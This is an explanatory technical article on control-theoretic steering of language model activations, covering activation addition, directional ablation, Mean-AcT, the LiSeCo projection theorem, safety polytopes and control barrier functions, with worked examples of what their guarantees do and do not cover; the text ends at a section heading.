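# Control-theoretic steering of language models and its formal guarantees

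## How a language model can be treated as a system to be controlled

Control theory studies how to choose the inputs to a changing system so that the system stays near a target or within bounds. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants and power grids. A large language model, which generates text one small piece at a time, also passes through a sequence of internal states between prompt and answer. Some researchers now describe those states with the same equations. They compute small changes to the states while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. Work that joins the two fields accelerated from 2023, according to the survey *When control meets large language models* by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026).

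Control theory is attractive here because it can provide proofs. For many physical systems, an engineer can prove that a temperature or an angle will stay within a stated range, and most methods of influencing a language model offer no comparable guarantee. But a proof covers only the quantity that appears in it. For a language model, that quantity is usually a vector of numbers from the middle of the model's computation rather than the text users care about.

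### The vocabulary of control

A house with central heating illustrates most of the terms. The *state* is the temperature of the rooms. The *input* is the heat from the boiler, which the controller sets. The *setpoint* is the temperature the owner wants, say 20 °C, and the *error* is the gap between the setpoint and the state. A *disturbance* is anything else that changes the state, such as an open window. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next temperature from the current temperature, the input and the disturbance.

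A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning is an open-loop controller. It delivers the same heat on mild and freezing days. A thermostat is a closed-loop, or feedback, controller. It measures the temperature and adjusts the heat, so it adds more when an open window cools the room. But feedback depends on its sensor. A thermostat above a radiator can hold its own reading at 20 °C while the bedroom stays cold.

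### From a prompt to the next token

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. The layer adds their outputs to it, as in the equations that Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) give in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*:

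a = x(t) + Attention(Norm(x(t)))

x(t+1) = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Here Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The running sum passed from layer to layer is the *residual stream*, and its value for a token after a given layer is that token's *activation*, or hidden state. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

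Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, compress all this into the form that control theorists use. The name stands for Linear Semantic Control, a method for keeping activations inside a chosen region. With T layers,

x(0) = Embed(prompt), x(t+1) = layer(x(t)), output = Unembed(x(T)),

where "layer" stands for a different function at each t. A controller adds a vector u(t) of its own to the activation before the next layer receives it:

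x(t+1) = layer(x(t) + u(t))

The activation x(t) is the state, the layers are the dynamics and u(t) is the input. The controller is closed-loop if u(t) depends on the current x(t). *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses this setup with a feedback rule at every layer. It applies the correction only at the last token of the prompt, because finding the best subset of token positions is a combinatorial problem with a different answer for each model.

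The compressed equation omits the effect of attention, which makes a token's next activation depend on the activations of earlier tokens as well as its own. Strictly, the state is the activations of all these tokens together. However, if a controller acts only on the newest token, the earlier tokens' activations stay fixed during that pass, so the compressed equation is accurate.

### Depth and generation: two meanings of time

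In the layer equation, the time variable t counts layers and resets to zero for every new token. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) treats depth as time in this way. So do Nguyen and colleagues, who contrast their approach with earlier control-theoretic work on token-by-token generation.

Nosrati and colleagues formalize the token-by-token picture, in which the state is the entire sequence of tokens so far. At each step, the controller either supplies a token, which is added to the sequence, or supplies nothing, in which case the model draws a token from its own probabilities and adds that. The state therefore grows by one token per step, whereas an activation has the same number of components at every layer. The states are discrete and the transitions involve chance. A prompt is a run of inputs that the user chooses before the model has generated anything,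 so prompting is a form of open-loop control.

The two pictures are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe text generation as a trajectory through a space of meanings, but the trajectory in their equations runs through the layers of a single forward pass.

Suppose a controller keeps the activation inside some region at every layer of a pass. At the end of that pass the model draws one token, and the next pass starts from a longer sequence and a new initial vector. The controller can act again in that pass and in all later ones, but the resulting guarantee covers each pass separately. Toxicity and falsehood are properties of the whole sequence, since two words that are harmless apart can make an insult together. In practice, when Cheng and Amo Alonso pushed continuations of English prompts toward Spanish, the small model Gemma-2-2B needed several tokens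 to change language, although the controller acted in every pass.

A theorem about which token sequences a prompt can produce does not bound any particular activation. Theorems that an error eventually settles do not carry over to control across layers either, because they need many steps and a model has a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen. Nosrati and colleagues list safety over long horizons as unresolved even for closed-loop activation controllers.

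### Three ways of steering an activation

*Activation steering* is the general term for changing a model's activations while it runs. Researchers used it before most of them described it in control terms. Three methods recur throughout the control literature, either as methods to explain or as baselines to outperform.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", pad them to equal length, run the model on each and record the activations at a chosen layer. The difference between the two records is the steering vector r. When a user's prompt arrives, they add a multiple of r to its activations at the same layer and let the forward pass continue:

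x → x + αr

The number α sets the steering strength. In their example, the unaltered model completes "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered model continues "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The method needs only two prompts and no optimisation, though the researchers search for a good layer and α. They find the middle layers most effective. Later versions replace the single pair with two contrasting sets of texts and take r as the difference between the two sets' mean activations.

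Directional Ablation removes a feature where Activation Addition would strengthen or weaken it. Its steering vector r has length one, and the method subtracts from x whatever part of x points along r:

x → x − r(r·x)

If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r·x is 3, and removing that component from x leaves (0, 4). *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits the method to Arditi and colleagues and, as in the previous method, computes r from differences between activations on contrasting prompts. Later layers can write the same component back into the residual stream after a single subtraction, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes projecting one direction out at all 80 layers of a model, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) does the same at every layer and token position. The 80-layer version still left 9 and 5 instances of the unwanted behaviour in two runs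 on separate halves of the data.

The third method, Mean Activation Transport or Mean-AcT, addresses a flaw in how others compute their vectors. If a researcher measures the steering vectors for all layers at once on the unaltered model, the vector for layer 2 is correct only as long as nobody steers layer 1. Once somebody does, layer 2 receives different activations. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore proceed in order. They compute the shift for the first layer, run the model again with that shift in place, measure the activations that now reach the second layer, compute the second shift from those, and so on to the top. Each shift is a difference of means, for instance between non-toxic and toxic texts:

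r(t) = mean target activation − mean source activation, x(t) → x(t) + λr(t)

The strength λ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which moves the source mean onto the target mean. In the reported tests, estimating layer by layer conditioned the model more effectively than estimating all layers at once.

Rodríguez and colleagues point out a weakness of a constant shift. Suppose one component of the activation averages 2 on toxic texts and 5 on non-toxic ones, so the method adds 3. A toxic text whose component is already 6 ends up at 9, which may be outside the range the later layers received in training. In the model they examined, the spread of values also differs between toxic and non-toxic texts, so matching the means does not match the distributions. Their variant rescales each component as well as shifting it and, when the aim is to suppress a concept, changes only values inside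 the range seen in their data.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods are open-loop or closed-loop. Nosrati and colleagues generally class activation methods as state feedback. Cheng and Amo Alonso object that Activation Addition applies the same push without checking whether the text needs it. Under the strict definition, feedback must depend on the state measured during the run, so Activation Addition and Mean-AcT are open-loop because their vectors are computed before the user's prompt arrives. Directional Ablation does use feedback, because the amount it subtracts is r·x, computed from the current activation. Nguyen and colleagues interpret all three as proportional controllers, the simplest type of feedback controller, in which the correction is a multiple of the error. Their setpoint is the activation on target texts, and their error is an average over two training sets.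 For Mean-AcT, the feedback therefore operates while the researcher computes the vectors and doesn't involve the individual user's text.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the layers themselves. A developer trains the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, or on people's preferences between answers, and this alters the weights for every later prompt. In the heating example, this is like insulating the house. Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use low-rank adapters. They freeze each large weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536. Cheng and Amo Alonso group low-rank adaptation with the other weight-based methods because it also changes the function each layer computes.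 Proponents of steering regularly cite the side effects of such changes. Rodríguez and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both refer to earlier findings that fine-tuning can damage performance on unrelated tasks.

In the layer equation, fine-tuning replaces the function "layer", prompting changes the starting point x(0), and activation steering supplies u(t). Other methods edit the next-token probabilities after the forward pass, usually with help from an external classifier.

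### Probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A feedback controller for activations needs a sensor. The usual choice is a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether the text has some attribute. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's components and passes it through an increasing function ν, often one that turns any number into a probability:

f(x) = ν(w·x)

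To build toxicity probes, Cheng and Amo Alonso scored about 30,000 online comments with an existing toxicity classifier, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and trained one probe per layer on four-fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, the probes for the middle layers were right about 90 per cent of the time. Sentiment probes reached about 80 per cent, and probes that told English from Spanish came close to 100. Toxicity probes for one model, Llama-3-8B, lost little accuracy with as few as 250 training examples. The probes are therefore fairly accurate on texts like those in the training set, but the toxicity probe learns to imitate the classifier that supplied its labels, including that classifier's errors.

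The *linear representation hypothesis* explains why such a simple sensor might work. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Linear probes and all three steering methods above depend on this hypothesis. Some evidence favours it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, directions fitted on two separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Other work, such as *From Directions to Cones*, examines representations of true and false statements that span several dimensions.

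The hypothesis also combines the claim that a linear probe can read a concept from an activation with the claim that moving the activation along the same direction changes the concept in the output. One can be true without the other. High probe accuracy supports the first claim. For the second, Cheng and Amo Alonso found that even extreme settings left some toxic and negative text, and concluded that a concept may be linearly readable without being exactly controllable by linear means.

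### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso use "steering" for any intervention that biases a model's activations or outputs toward a desired result without guaranteeing it. They reserve "control" for a mechanism that enforces a constraint, usually a numerical range, with a formal guarantee. Steering involves choosing a direction and a strength, whereas control involves first defining the acceptable set and then computing a correction that provably ends inside it.

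The difference matters in practice because choosing a steering strength is a poor substitute for setting a constraint. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) warns that behaviour may change suddenly once the steering strength α passes some threshold. A small increase in α can therefore have a large effect, and a value that worked on test prompts is not guaranteed to work on the next one.

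Steering and control overlap more than their definitions suggest. Directional Ablation makes r·x exactly zero for every prompt, which is an enforced constraint on the activation, although the literature classifies the method as steering. If the threshold in LiSeCo's formula is set to a probability of one half, its correction becomes the same subtraction, but along the probe's direction and only when the probe's score is too high. The substantive difference is whether the constraint corresponds to anything a user wants. Cheng and Amo Alonso claim control over activations and describe control over the model's behaviour as an open problem.

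### What a guarantee may cover

Someone who claims that a controller "prevents toxic output" may have proved a statement about the activation, a classifier's score or the generated text.

A guarantee about the activation is a claim such as "after layer 12, the vector x + u lies in a given region of the space." The proof is geometric, and anyone with access to the model's internals can check the claim on each pass.

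A guarantee about a *classifier's score* might be that the estimated probability of toxicity stays below 1 per cent. Cheng and Amo Alonso define the allowed region at a layer as the set of activations to which that layer's own probe gives an acceptable score, so bounding the activation is equivalent to bounding that probe's score. The bound needs separate evidence for any other classifier, such as a probe trained on different data or a program that scores the finished text.

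Some properties of the *text* are easy to guarantee. For example, setting a token's probability to zero ensures that the model never generates it. Toxicity can't be defined by a list of tokens, and researchers usually measure it with another classifier. In the LiSeCo experiments, the same scorer labelled the training comments for the toxicity probes and judged the steered text. The results on toxic output are therefore also about a score, though the scorer computes it from words.

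Cheng and Amo Alonso state a sufficient condition for passing from the activation to the attribute of the output. Let f be the probe at some layer and let a be the function that scores the output. The condition is

f(x) = a(remaining layers applied to x), for every x in the activation space.

If the probe's score for an activation always equals the score of the resulting output, an activation with an acceptable probe score must lead to an output with an acceptable score. The proof takes a few lines. The only difficulty is the premise, which they concede rarely holds in practice. A probe that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time does not satisfy it. The two scores must be equal even at activations that no ordinary text produces, and a correction may push an activation to such a point, where the probe had no training data. The premise also treats the output's score as a function of one activation,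 although a text of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes, with a token chosen after each.

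## Proofs for a single layer: moving an activation into an allowed region

The simplest guarantee in this literature concerns one activation at one layer. A probe scores the activation, the user decides which scores are acceptable, and a formula gives the smallest change that brings the score within those limits. Cheng and Amo Alonso first posted this method, LiSeCo, in 2024, and their revised paper gives the problem, the formula and a proof. The proof assumes nothing about how the layers transform activations, so it does not cover anything the layers do after the change.

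### From a range of scores to a region

The user starts with a range of acceptable scores, from α_min to α_max. For toxicity, it might run from 0 to 0.1. Each controlled layer has its own linear probe ν(W·x), with an increasing function ν such as the logistic function, whose output is a probability. The allowed region at that layer contains every activation x that satisfies

α_min ≤ ν(W·x) ≤ α_max

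An increasing function has an inverse, so the same condition becomes

ν⁻¹(α_min) ≤ W·x ≤ ν⁻¹(α_max)

The allowed region is a slab, the space between two parallel flat boundaries perpendicular to W. If the user sets only an upper limit, the region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a single flat boundary. In a model whose activations have 4,096 components, the slab restricts one direction and leaves the other 4,095 free. Two activations with the same W·x are therefore equally acceptable, however much they differ otherwise.

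### The problem over all layers, and the relaxation

Cheng and Amo Alonso begin with a problem that covers the whole forward pass. They write θ(t) for the correction at layer t, which is the input u(t) of the layer equation, and look for the corrections that

minimise the sum of |θ(t)|² over the controlled layers, subject to

α_min ≤ ν(W(t)·(x(t) + θ(t))) ≤ α_max at every controlled layer,

x(t+1) = layer(x(t) + θ(t)), and x(0) = Embed(prompt).

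The quantity |θ|² is the squared length of a correction. Its sum is a proxy for text quality, because smaller changes to the activations should keep the output closer to what the unaltered model would have written. The dynamics matter because a correction at layer 10 changes the activation at layer 11, and therefore the correction needed there.

Control engineers usually solve such problems by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step to the first. But a language model's layers are strongly nonlinear, so no formula gives the solution, and a numerical search may find corrections that are only locally optimal. The search also needs gradients through the model on every forward pass, and so for every token.

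They therefore relax the problem by dropping the dynamics from it. When the pass reaches a controlled layer, the controller takes the current activation as given and solves a much smaller problem:

minimise |θ|² subject to α_min ≤ ν(W·(x + θ)) ≤ α_max

The model then applies the next layer to the corrected activation, and the controller solves a new problem at that layer. The activation it measures includes the effects of all earlier corrections, so the method is closed-loop even though it never predicts those effects.

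### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives the solution of the small problem in three cases:

| Score before the correction | Correction θ |
|---|---|
| ν(W·x) above α_max | W (ν⁻¹(α_max) − W·x) / \|W\|² |
| ν(W·x) below α_min | W (ν⁻¹(α_min) − W·x) / \|W\|² |
| within the range | 0 |

The shortest correction is a multiple of W, because any part perpendicular to W would add length without changing W·x. A correction cW changes W·x by c|W|². If the score is too high, the shortest correction that reaches the upper boundary has c = (ν⁻¹(α_max) − W·x)/|W|², which gives the formula in the table. The same argument with the lower boundary covers a score that is too low. In effect, the correction replaces the activation's component along W with one that makes the score equal to the limit.

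Cheng and Amo Alonso derive the result from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. Their appendix prints ν(α) in places where the formula needs ν⁻¹(α), so the version in the main text is the better one to implement. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives the same formula for a lower limit on a linear score, but adds 0.000001 to the denominator for numerical stability. Each correction therefore stops slightly short of the boundary, and the code no longer satisfies the constraint exactly. If |W|² is 25, the shortfall is about 0.000004% of the original gap, which is harmless in practice.

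### A worked example

Suppose activations have two components, the probe is logistic with W = (3, 4), and the user wants a toxicity score of at most p = 0.1. The current activation is x = (1, 1). Then W·x = 7, which gives a score of about 0.999, far above the limit.

The inverse of the logistic function is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −2.197 at p = 0.1. The squared length of W is 9 + 16 = 25. The correction is therefore

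θ = (−2.197 − 7)/25 × (3, 4) ≈ (−1.10, −1.47)

The corrected activation is about (−0.10, −0.47). Its weighted sum is −2.197, so its score is exactly 0.1.

This correction has length 1.84. Changing only the first component would also work, but would require a move of length 3.07. An activation at (0, 0), which scores 0.5, needs a correction of length 0.44, and one at (−1, 0), which scores 0.047, needs none. Activation Addition would move all three activations by the same amount. The formula puts every activation that was over the limit exactly on the boundary, whether its original score was 0.11 or 0.999.

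If the user lowers the limit to a toxicity probability of one in a million, the target for W·x drops to −13.8 and the correction grows to a length of 4.16, only just over twice the earlier one. The theorem covers this case too. But the toxicity probes in the LiSeCo experiments were trained on about 24,000 comments, too few to check a frequency of one in a million. The limit fixes a position along W, which corresponds to the stated probability of toxicity only if the probe's scores match real frequencies at such low probabilities.

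Cheng and Amo Alonso also solve the reverse problem, in which the user caps |θ|² at some value β and the controller lowers the score as much as possible within that cap. The solution is a step of fixed length √β along the probe's direction. With β = 1, the activation in the example moves from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), and its score falls only to 0.88. This is ordinary activation steering with the probe's weights as the steering vector, and it limits how far the activation moves without guaranteeing a particular score.

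### What the theorem covers and what the relaxation gives up

The theorem guarantees that the probe's score at that layer lies between α_min and α_max after the correction. This holds for any prompt and every controlled layer, because the formula works for any activation.

The guarantee holds only until something else changes the activation. *DIAL* (2026) uses the same shortest move into a half-space, and a small trained network predicts the direction and threshold from the current context. It can then adjust the activation's length back toward its original value, but according to its appendix, the adjusted activation may leave the half-space. In the example above, with a limit of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the correction lowers the score of (1, 1) to 0.9 and shortens the vector to about a third of its length. Stretching the vector back to full length raises the score to 0.998, above the limit.

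The theorem does not limit how the next layer changes the activation. That layer may move the activation back out of the region, in which case the controller corrects it again. The proof does not show that these corrections shrink from layer to layer, or that they have any lasting effect on the token the model outputs.

The relaxation also doesn't always minimize the total intervention, measured here as the sum of squared corrections. Suppose a two-layer system has one-component activations that must be at most 1 at both layers. The activation starts at exactly 1 and doubles between the layers. LiSeCo does nothing at the first layer, because 1 is allowed, then subtracts 1 at the second layer, for a total of 1. A controller that accounted for the doubling would subtract 0.4 at the first layer, leaving 0.6, which doubles to 1.2, and then subtract 0.2 at the second, for a total of 0.2. Both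 controllers satisfy every constraint, but LiSeCo's total is five times as large.

Cheng and Amo Alonso accept this loss for two reasons. First, dynamic programming could not guarantee the best corrections for such nonlinear layers anyway. Second, the quantity they minimise only keeps the output close to the original model's, while the user's limit is a constraint that the relaxed problem still enforces in full. In exchange, they get a formula that takes almost no computation to evaluate.

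The second reason is sound as far as the limit is concerned, but only experiments can show whether the extra intervention harms the text. One of their tests suggests it can. When they corrected every layer instead of only those from layer 8 on, the perplexity of Mistral-7B's output rose from 11.8 to 41.8. Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under another model. They suspect that the earliest layers are still building a representation of the input, so the damage may come from where the corrections fall as well as from their total size. Linear quadratic regulators instead put an approximate version of the dynamics back into the calculation.

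### Several constraints at once: SaP

A single slab is a crude description of a broad attribute. Unsafe text includes threats, fraud advice and invasions of privacy, and one direction may not separate all of it from harmless text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, bound the region with several linear constraints. They call the method SaP, for Safety Polytope, a polytope being a region with flat faces. With K constraints, an activation is allowed only if

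φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K,

where φ_k is the direction of a constraint and ξ_k its threshold.

The vector z is the output of a *concept encoder*, which computes 16,384 weighted sums of the activation's components and replaces the negative ones with zero, to try to give different concepts separate features. The constraints are linear in these features. In the space of the original activations, the boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at folds, and the region need not be convex. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an alternative, criticises SaP for its linear boundaries, but that criticism applies to the encoded features and not to the raw activation.

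The flat faces come from the theory of sequential decisions under cost limits. If several policies each keep their expected costs within budget, any random mixture of them does too, so the mixtures of known safe policies form a convex region of safe policies. Chen and colleagues apply this shape to activations by analogy. The theorem concerns averages over whole sequences of decisions and gives no guarantee for a single activation.

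The training procedure learns the constraints from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. A safe example must satisfy every constraint by some margin, while an unsafe one must violate the constraint that the procedure assigns to it. The procedure spreads unsafe examples across the constraints so that one constraint doesn't handle them all. Some constraints then specialised, although the training didn't require it. In a set of texts about child abuse, one responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

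#### How much more several constraints can express

The gain from adding constraints depends on the attribute. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy at identifying misinformation was 55 per cent with one constraint, little better than guessing, and 75.5 per cent with ten. For drug abuse, accuracy was 93.7 per cent with one constraint, and adding more did not help. When Chen and colleagues trained on all 14 categories of harm together, the gain over a single constraint was only one or two percentage points on each of their three models. They also found that many constraints stayed inactive during training.

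Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) studied this redundancy in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. With random starting directions, the best number of constraints for a category of harm ranged from 5 to 25 on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and for some categories the extra constraints duplicated existing ones. They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features, and chose starting directions from clusters of unsafe examples. Two constraints were then enough for 10 of the 14 categories, and for 12 of 14 on the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

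Using fewer constraints sometimes lowered accuracy. On the small model, accuracy on child abuse fell from 93 to 83 per cent. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, a measure of separation that is normally defined only for two or more clusters, so their figure of two does not rule out that one constraint would have done as well. They tested classification and did not use the regions to steer any model.

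#### What several constraints cost

A formula gives the shortest correction for one linear constraint. With several, correcting for each in turn can undo earlier corrections. Suppose an activation's first component must be at most 0 and its second must be no larger than its first. The point (1, 1) breaks only the first constraint. The shortest correction for it leads to (0, 1), which breaks the second, and correcting that leads to (0.5, 0.5), which breaks the first again. Repeating these steps gets closer and closer to (0, 0), the nearest allowed point, but never reaches it. Several constraints may also contradict each other and leave no allowed activation, which cannot happen with a single linear constraint.

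SaP therefore treats the constraints together. For each new token, Chen and colleagues look for the activation h that solves

minimise ‖x − h‖₁ subject to φ_k·z(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all components. An exact solution would satisfy every constraint, as in LiSeCo. But the encoder rules out a simple formula, so they replace the constraints with penalties for violating them and take 100 steps of gradient descent on the combined total.

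This procedure does not guarantee that the result lies inside the region. The search can stop too early, or the penalty can be too weak. In the two-component example, suppose the penalty is 0.2 for each unit by which W·x exceeds its limit. Lowering the second component by one unit reduces W·x by 4, which cuts the penalty by 0.8 but adds 1 to the distance. Every possible move adds more distance than it removes in penalty, so the minimum is to leave the activation where it is, outside the region. Chen and colleagues set the penalty separately for each model, at values from 0.25 to 10, and acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory. SaP has a richer region than LiSeCo, but no proof that its corrected activations reach that region.

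The search also slows generation, since SaP takes 100 gradient steps while LiSeCo evaluates a formula once. Tran and colleagues also say that adding a constraint may require retraining the existing ones.

### What must hold for the score to mean anything

Theorem 4.1 requires only a probe whose weights are not all zero, an invertible ν, and limits that ν can reach. It would therefore hold even for a probe trained on random labels. The bounded score measures toxicity only if three further assumptions, all about data, are true.

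The attribute must be linearly readable from the activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave it to the user to verify this by training probes for the attribute. Even if the probes are accurate, the shape of the boundary remains uncertain. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared steering methods on seven models and four sets of concepts, and found that an activation's direction carries most of the information about a concept. A linear score also depends on the activation's length. With W = (3, 4), the activation (−0.2, −0.2) scores 0.20 and breaks a limit of 0.1, while (−0.4, −0.4), which points in the same direction, scores 0.06 and satisfies it. If only direction matters, the limit separates two activations that express the same thing. Length can't be ignored, though, because the same paper found that it affects how fluent strongly steered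 text remains.

The probe must also be accurate, and its training labels can introduce errors. For its defence against adversarial prompts, SaP labels every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem on how many examples suffice to learn a polytope to a given accuracy. The number grows roughly in proportion to K log K and to the inverse square of the margin between safe and unsafe examples. But the theorem assumes that a polytope separates the two kinds perfectly, and they concede that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. Accuracy may also not be enough for effective steering. On Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified activations with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for SaP, but gave a weaker defence when used for steering.

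Finally, the input must resemble the training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their guarantees as holding for such inputs. The bound on the probe's score holds for every input, but the score is a less reliable guide to the text when the input is unfamiliar. When they steered Gemma-2-2B from English to Spanish under the same limits on the probe's score, the average probability that its output was Spanish fell from 0.91 on familiar prompts to 0.29 on computer code.

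## Proofs that assume how activations move: barrier functions on hidden states

LiSeCo's theorem covers an activation only at the moment of correction. Proving that the activation stays inside a region also requires a rule for how it moves. Control engineers' standard tool for such proofs is the control barrier function, which they use for cars, drones and walking robots. Two methods from 2026, BarrierSteer and ODESteer, apply it to the activations of language models, while other researchers place barriers on text and dialogue or on idealised transformers whose layers form a continuum. Unlike LiSeCo, BarrierSteer and ODESteer allow regions with curved boundaries. But their proofs use simple rules of motion that their designers chose, so the guarantees depend on how well those rules match what the model and the code do.

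### Control barrier functions

Let b be a smooth function that is zero or positive inside the allowed region and negative outside it. The region is *forward invariant* if a state that starts in it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of this property to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a region is forward invariant exactly when ḃ ≥ 0 at every point on the boundary, where b = 0. Here ḃ is the rate of change of b as the state moves.

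That condition gives a controller no instructions until the state has reached the boundary. Requiring ḃ ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict. If b is a car's distance from a wall, the car could never drive any closer. The condition that Ames and colleagues present lies between the two:

ḃ ≥ −αb

Here α is a positive rate, unrelated to the steering strength in Activation Addition. If α is 0.5 per second, a car 10 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 5 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the wall it is zero. The general version replaces αb with any increasing function of b that equals zero when b is zero.

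The proof of forward invariance is short in the linear case. The rate of change of e^(αt)·b is e^(αt)·(ḃ + αb), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So e^(αt)·b never falls below its starting value b(0), and therefore

b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−αt)

If b(0) is zero or positive, b(t) can't become negative, so the state never leaves the region. If b(0) is negative, the violation shrinks at least exponentially, but the bound reaches zero only in the limit. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because the controller drives the state back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the region.

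The controller enters through the dynamics, which Ames and colleagues write as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) is the *drift*, the motion of the state without any input, and g(x) determines how the input u affects the state's motion. The function b is a *control barrier function* if at every state some permitted input satisfies ḃ ≥ −αb. Whether b qualifies depends on the system as well as the region. If the drift carries the state across the boundary at speed 3 and the strongest input can offset only 2, no controller can keep the state inside. The theorem also requires that the gradient ∇b is not zero on the boundary and that the input varies continuously with the state.

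Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) say in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* that finding a valid barrier function b is one of the method's main difficulties, and limits on the input make it harder.

### The smallest change to a nominal input

Usually a controller already exists for the main task, and the barrier only has to stop it from doing harm. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), written with cars in mind, builds the barrier condition into an optimisation problem that the controller solves while the system runs. In its simplest form, with u_nom for the input that the existing controller would choose, the problem is

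minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αb(x)

This is a *quadratic program*, meaning that its objective is quadratic in u and its constraint is linear. The constraint is linear even if the region is curved, because it uses only the value and gradient of b at the current state. The permitted inputs therefore form a half-space, and the solution is the nearest point in it. The geometry is the same as in LiSeCo, except that LiSeCo projects the activation itself rather than its motion.

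If the input sets the motion directly, so that ẋ = u, the solution is

u = u_nom + λ∇b(x), with λ = max(0, −∇b(x)·u_nom − αb(x)) / |∇b(x)|²

When the nominal input already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and the controller leaves the input unchanged. Garg and colleagues point out that inputs chosen this way are optimal only at each instant. The controller may make a tiny correction now that requires a large one later, as LiSeCo did in the two-layer example.

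### BarrierSteer: learning the barriers

Nobody can write down a formula for b for harmless activations, as an engineer can for a car, so Tran and colleagues' method, BarrierSteer, trains neural networks to serve as barriers. They run a model on pairs of queries and answers and record the activation after layer 20 for every token of the answer. An existing classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe, and all its tokens inherit the label, as in SaP. From 320 harmful behaviours and nine attack methods, they obtained about 2.75 million labelled activations for Gemma-2-9B, about 670,000 of them unsafe. They argue that tokens can inherit the answer's label because an activation reflects the query and all earlier tokens as well as the current one.

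By default they train four barriers, b_1 to b_4. Each is a small network of five layers that turns an activation into a single number. The training minimises two losses, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise:

safe activations: the sum over k of [−b_k(h)]₊

unsafe activations: [min_k b_k(h) + ε]₊

The first loss penalises every barrier that gives a safe activation a negative score. The second penalises an unsafe activation unless at least one barrier scores it at −ε or lower. Both are *hinge losses*, which are zero once the activation is on the correct side by the required margin, and the combined loss is a weighted sum of the two. If ε is 0.1, a safe activation with scores 2, −0.5, 1 and 3 has a loss of 0.5, and an unsafe activation whose lowest score is 0.3 has a loss of 0.4.

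Neither loss depends on how activations move, so the training produces classifiers. The assumed dynamics make them control barrier functions. BarrierSteer sets the drift to zero and lets the input move the activation in any direction at any speed, which gives ḣ = u. Some u then satisfies the barrier condition wherever ∇b is not zero, so almost any smooth classifier qualifies if its gradient is never zero on the boundary or outside the region. This assumption removes the difficulty that Garg and colleagues describe, but it also means that a classifier can be a control barrier function whether or not it classifies well.

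### BarrierSteer: correcting an activation

BarrierSteer treats each token as one time step. If h_t is the layer-20 activation for token t, the nominal velocity is h_t − h_(t−1). For the first token of an answer, h_(t−1) is the activation of the query.

If every barrier gives h_t a score of at least zero, the model continues with h_t unchanged. Otherwise the controller solves

minimise |u − (h_t − h_(t−1))|² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k

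and replaces h_t with h_(t−1) + u before the later layers run.

With one barrier, the formula from the previous subsection gives

corrected h_t = h_t + λ∇b(h_t), with λ = max(0, −∇b(h_t)·(h_t − h_(t−1)) − αb(h_t)) / |∇b(h_t)|²

BarrierSteer's correction pushes the hidden state along the barrier's gradient. The size of the push depends on the score and how fast the latest step lowered it. With two barriers, the correction also has a closed form, which accounts for the angle between their gradients. BarrierSteer, like LiSeCo, therefore doesn't need the gradient-descent search that SaP uses.

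#### Merging several barriers

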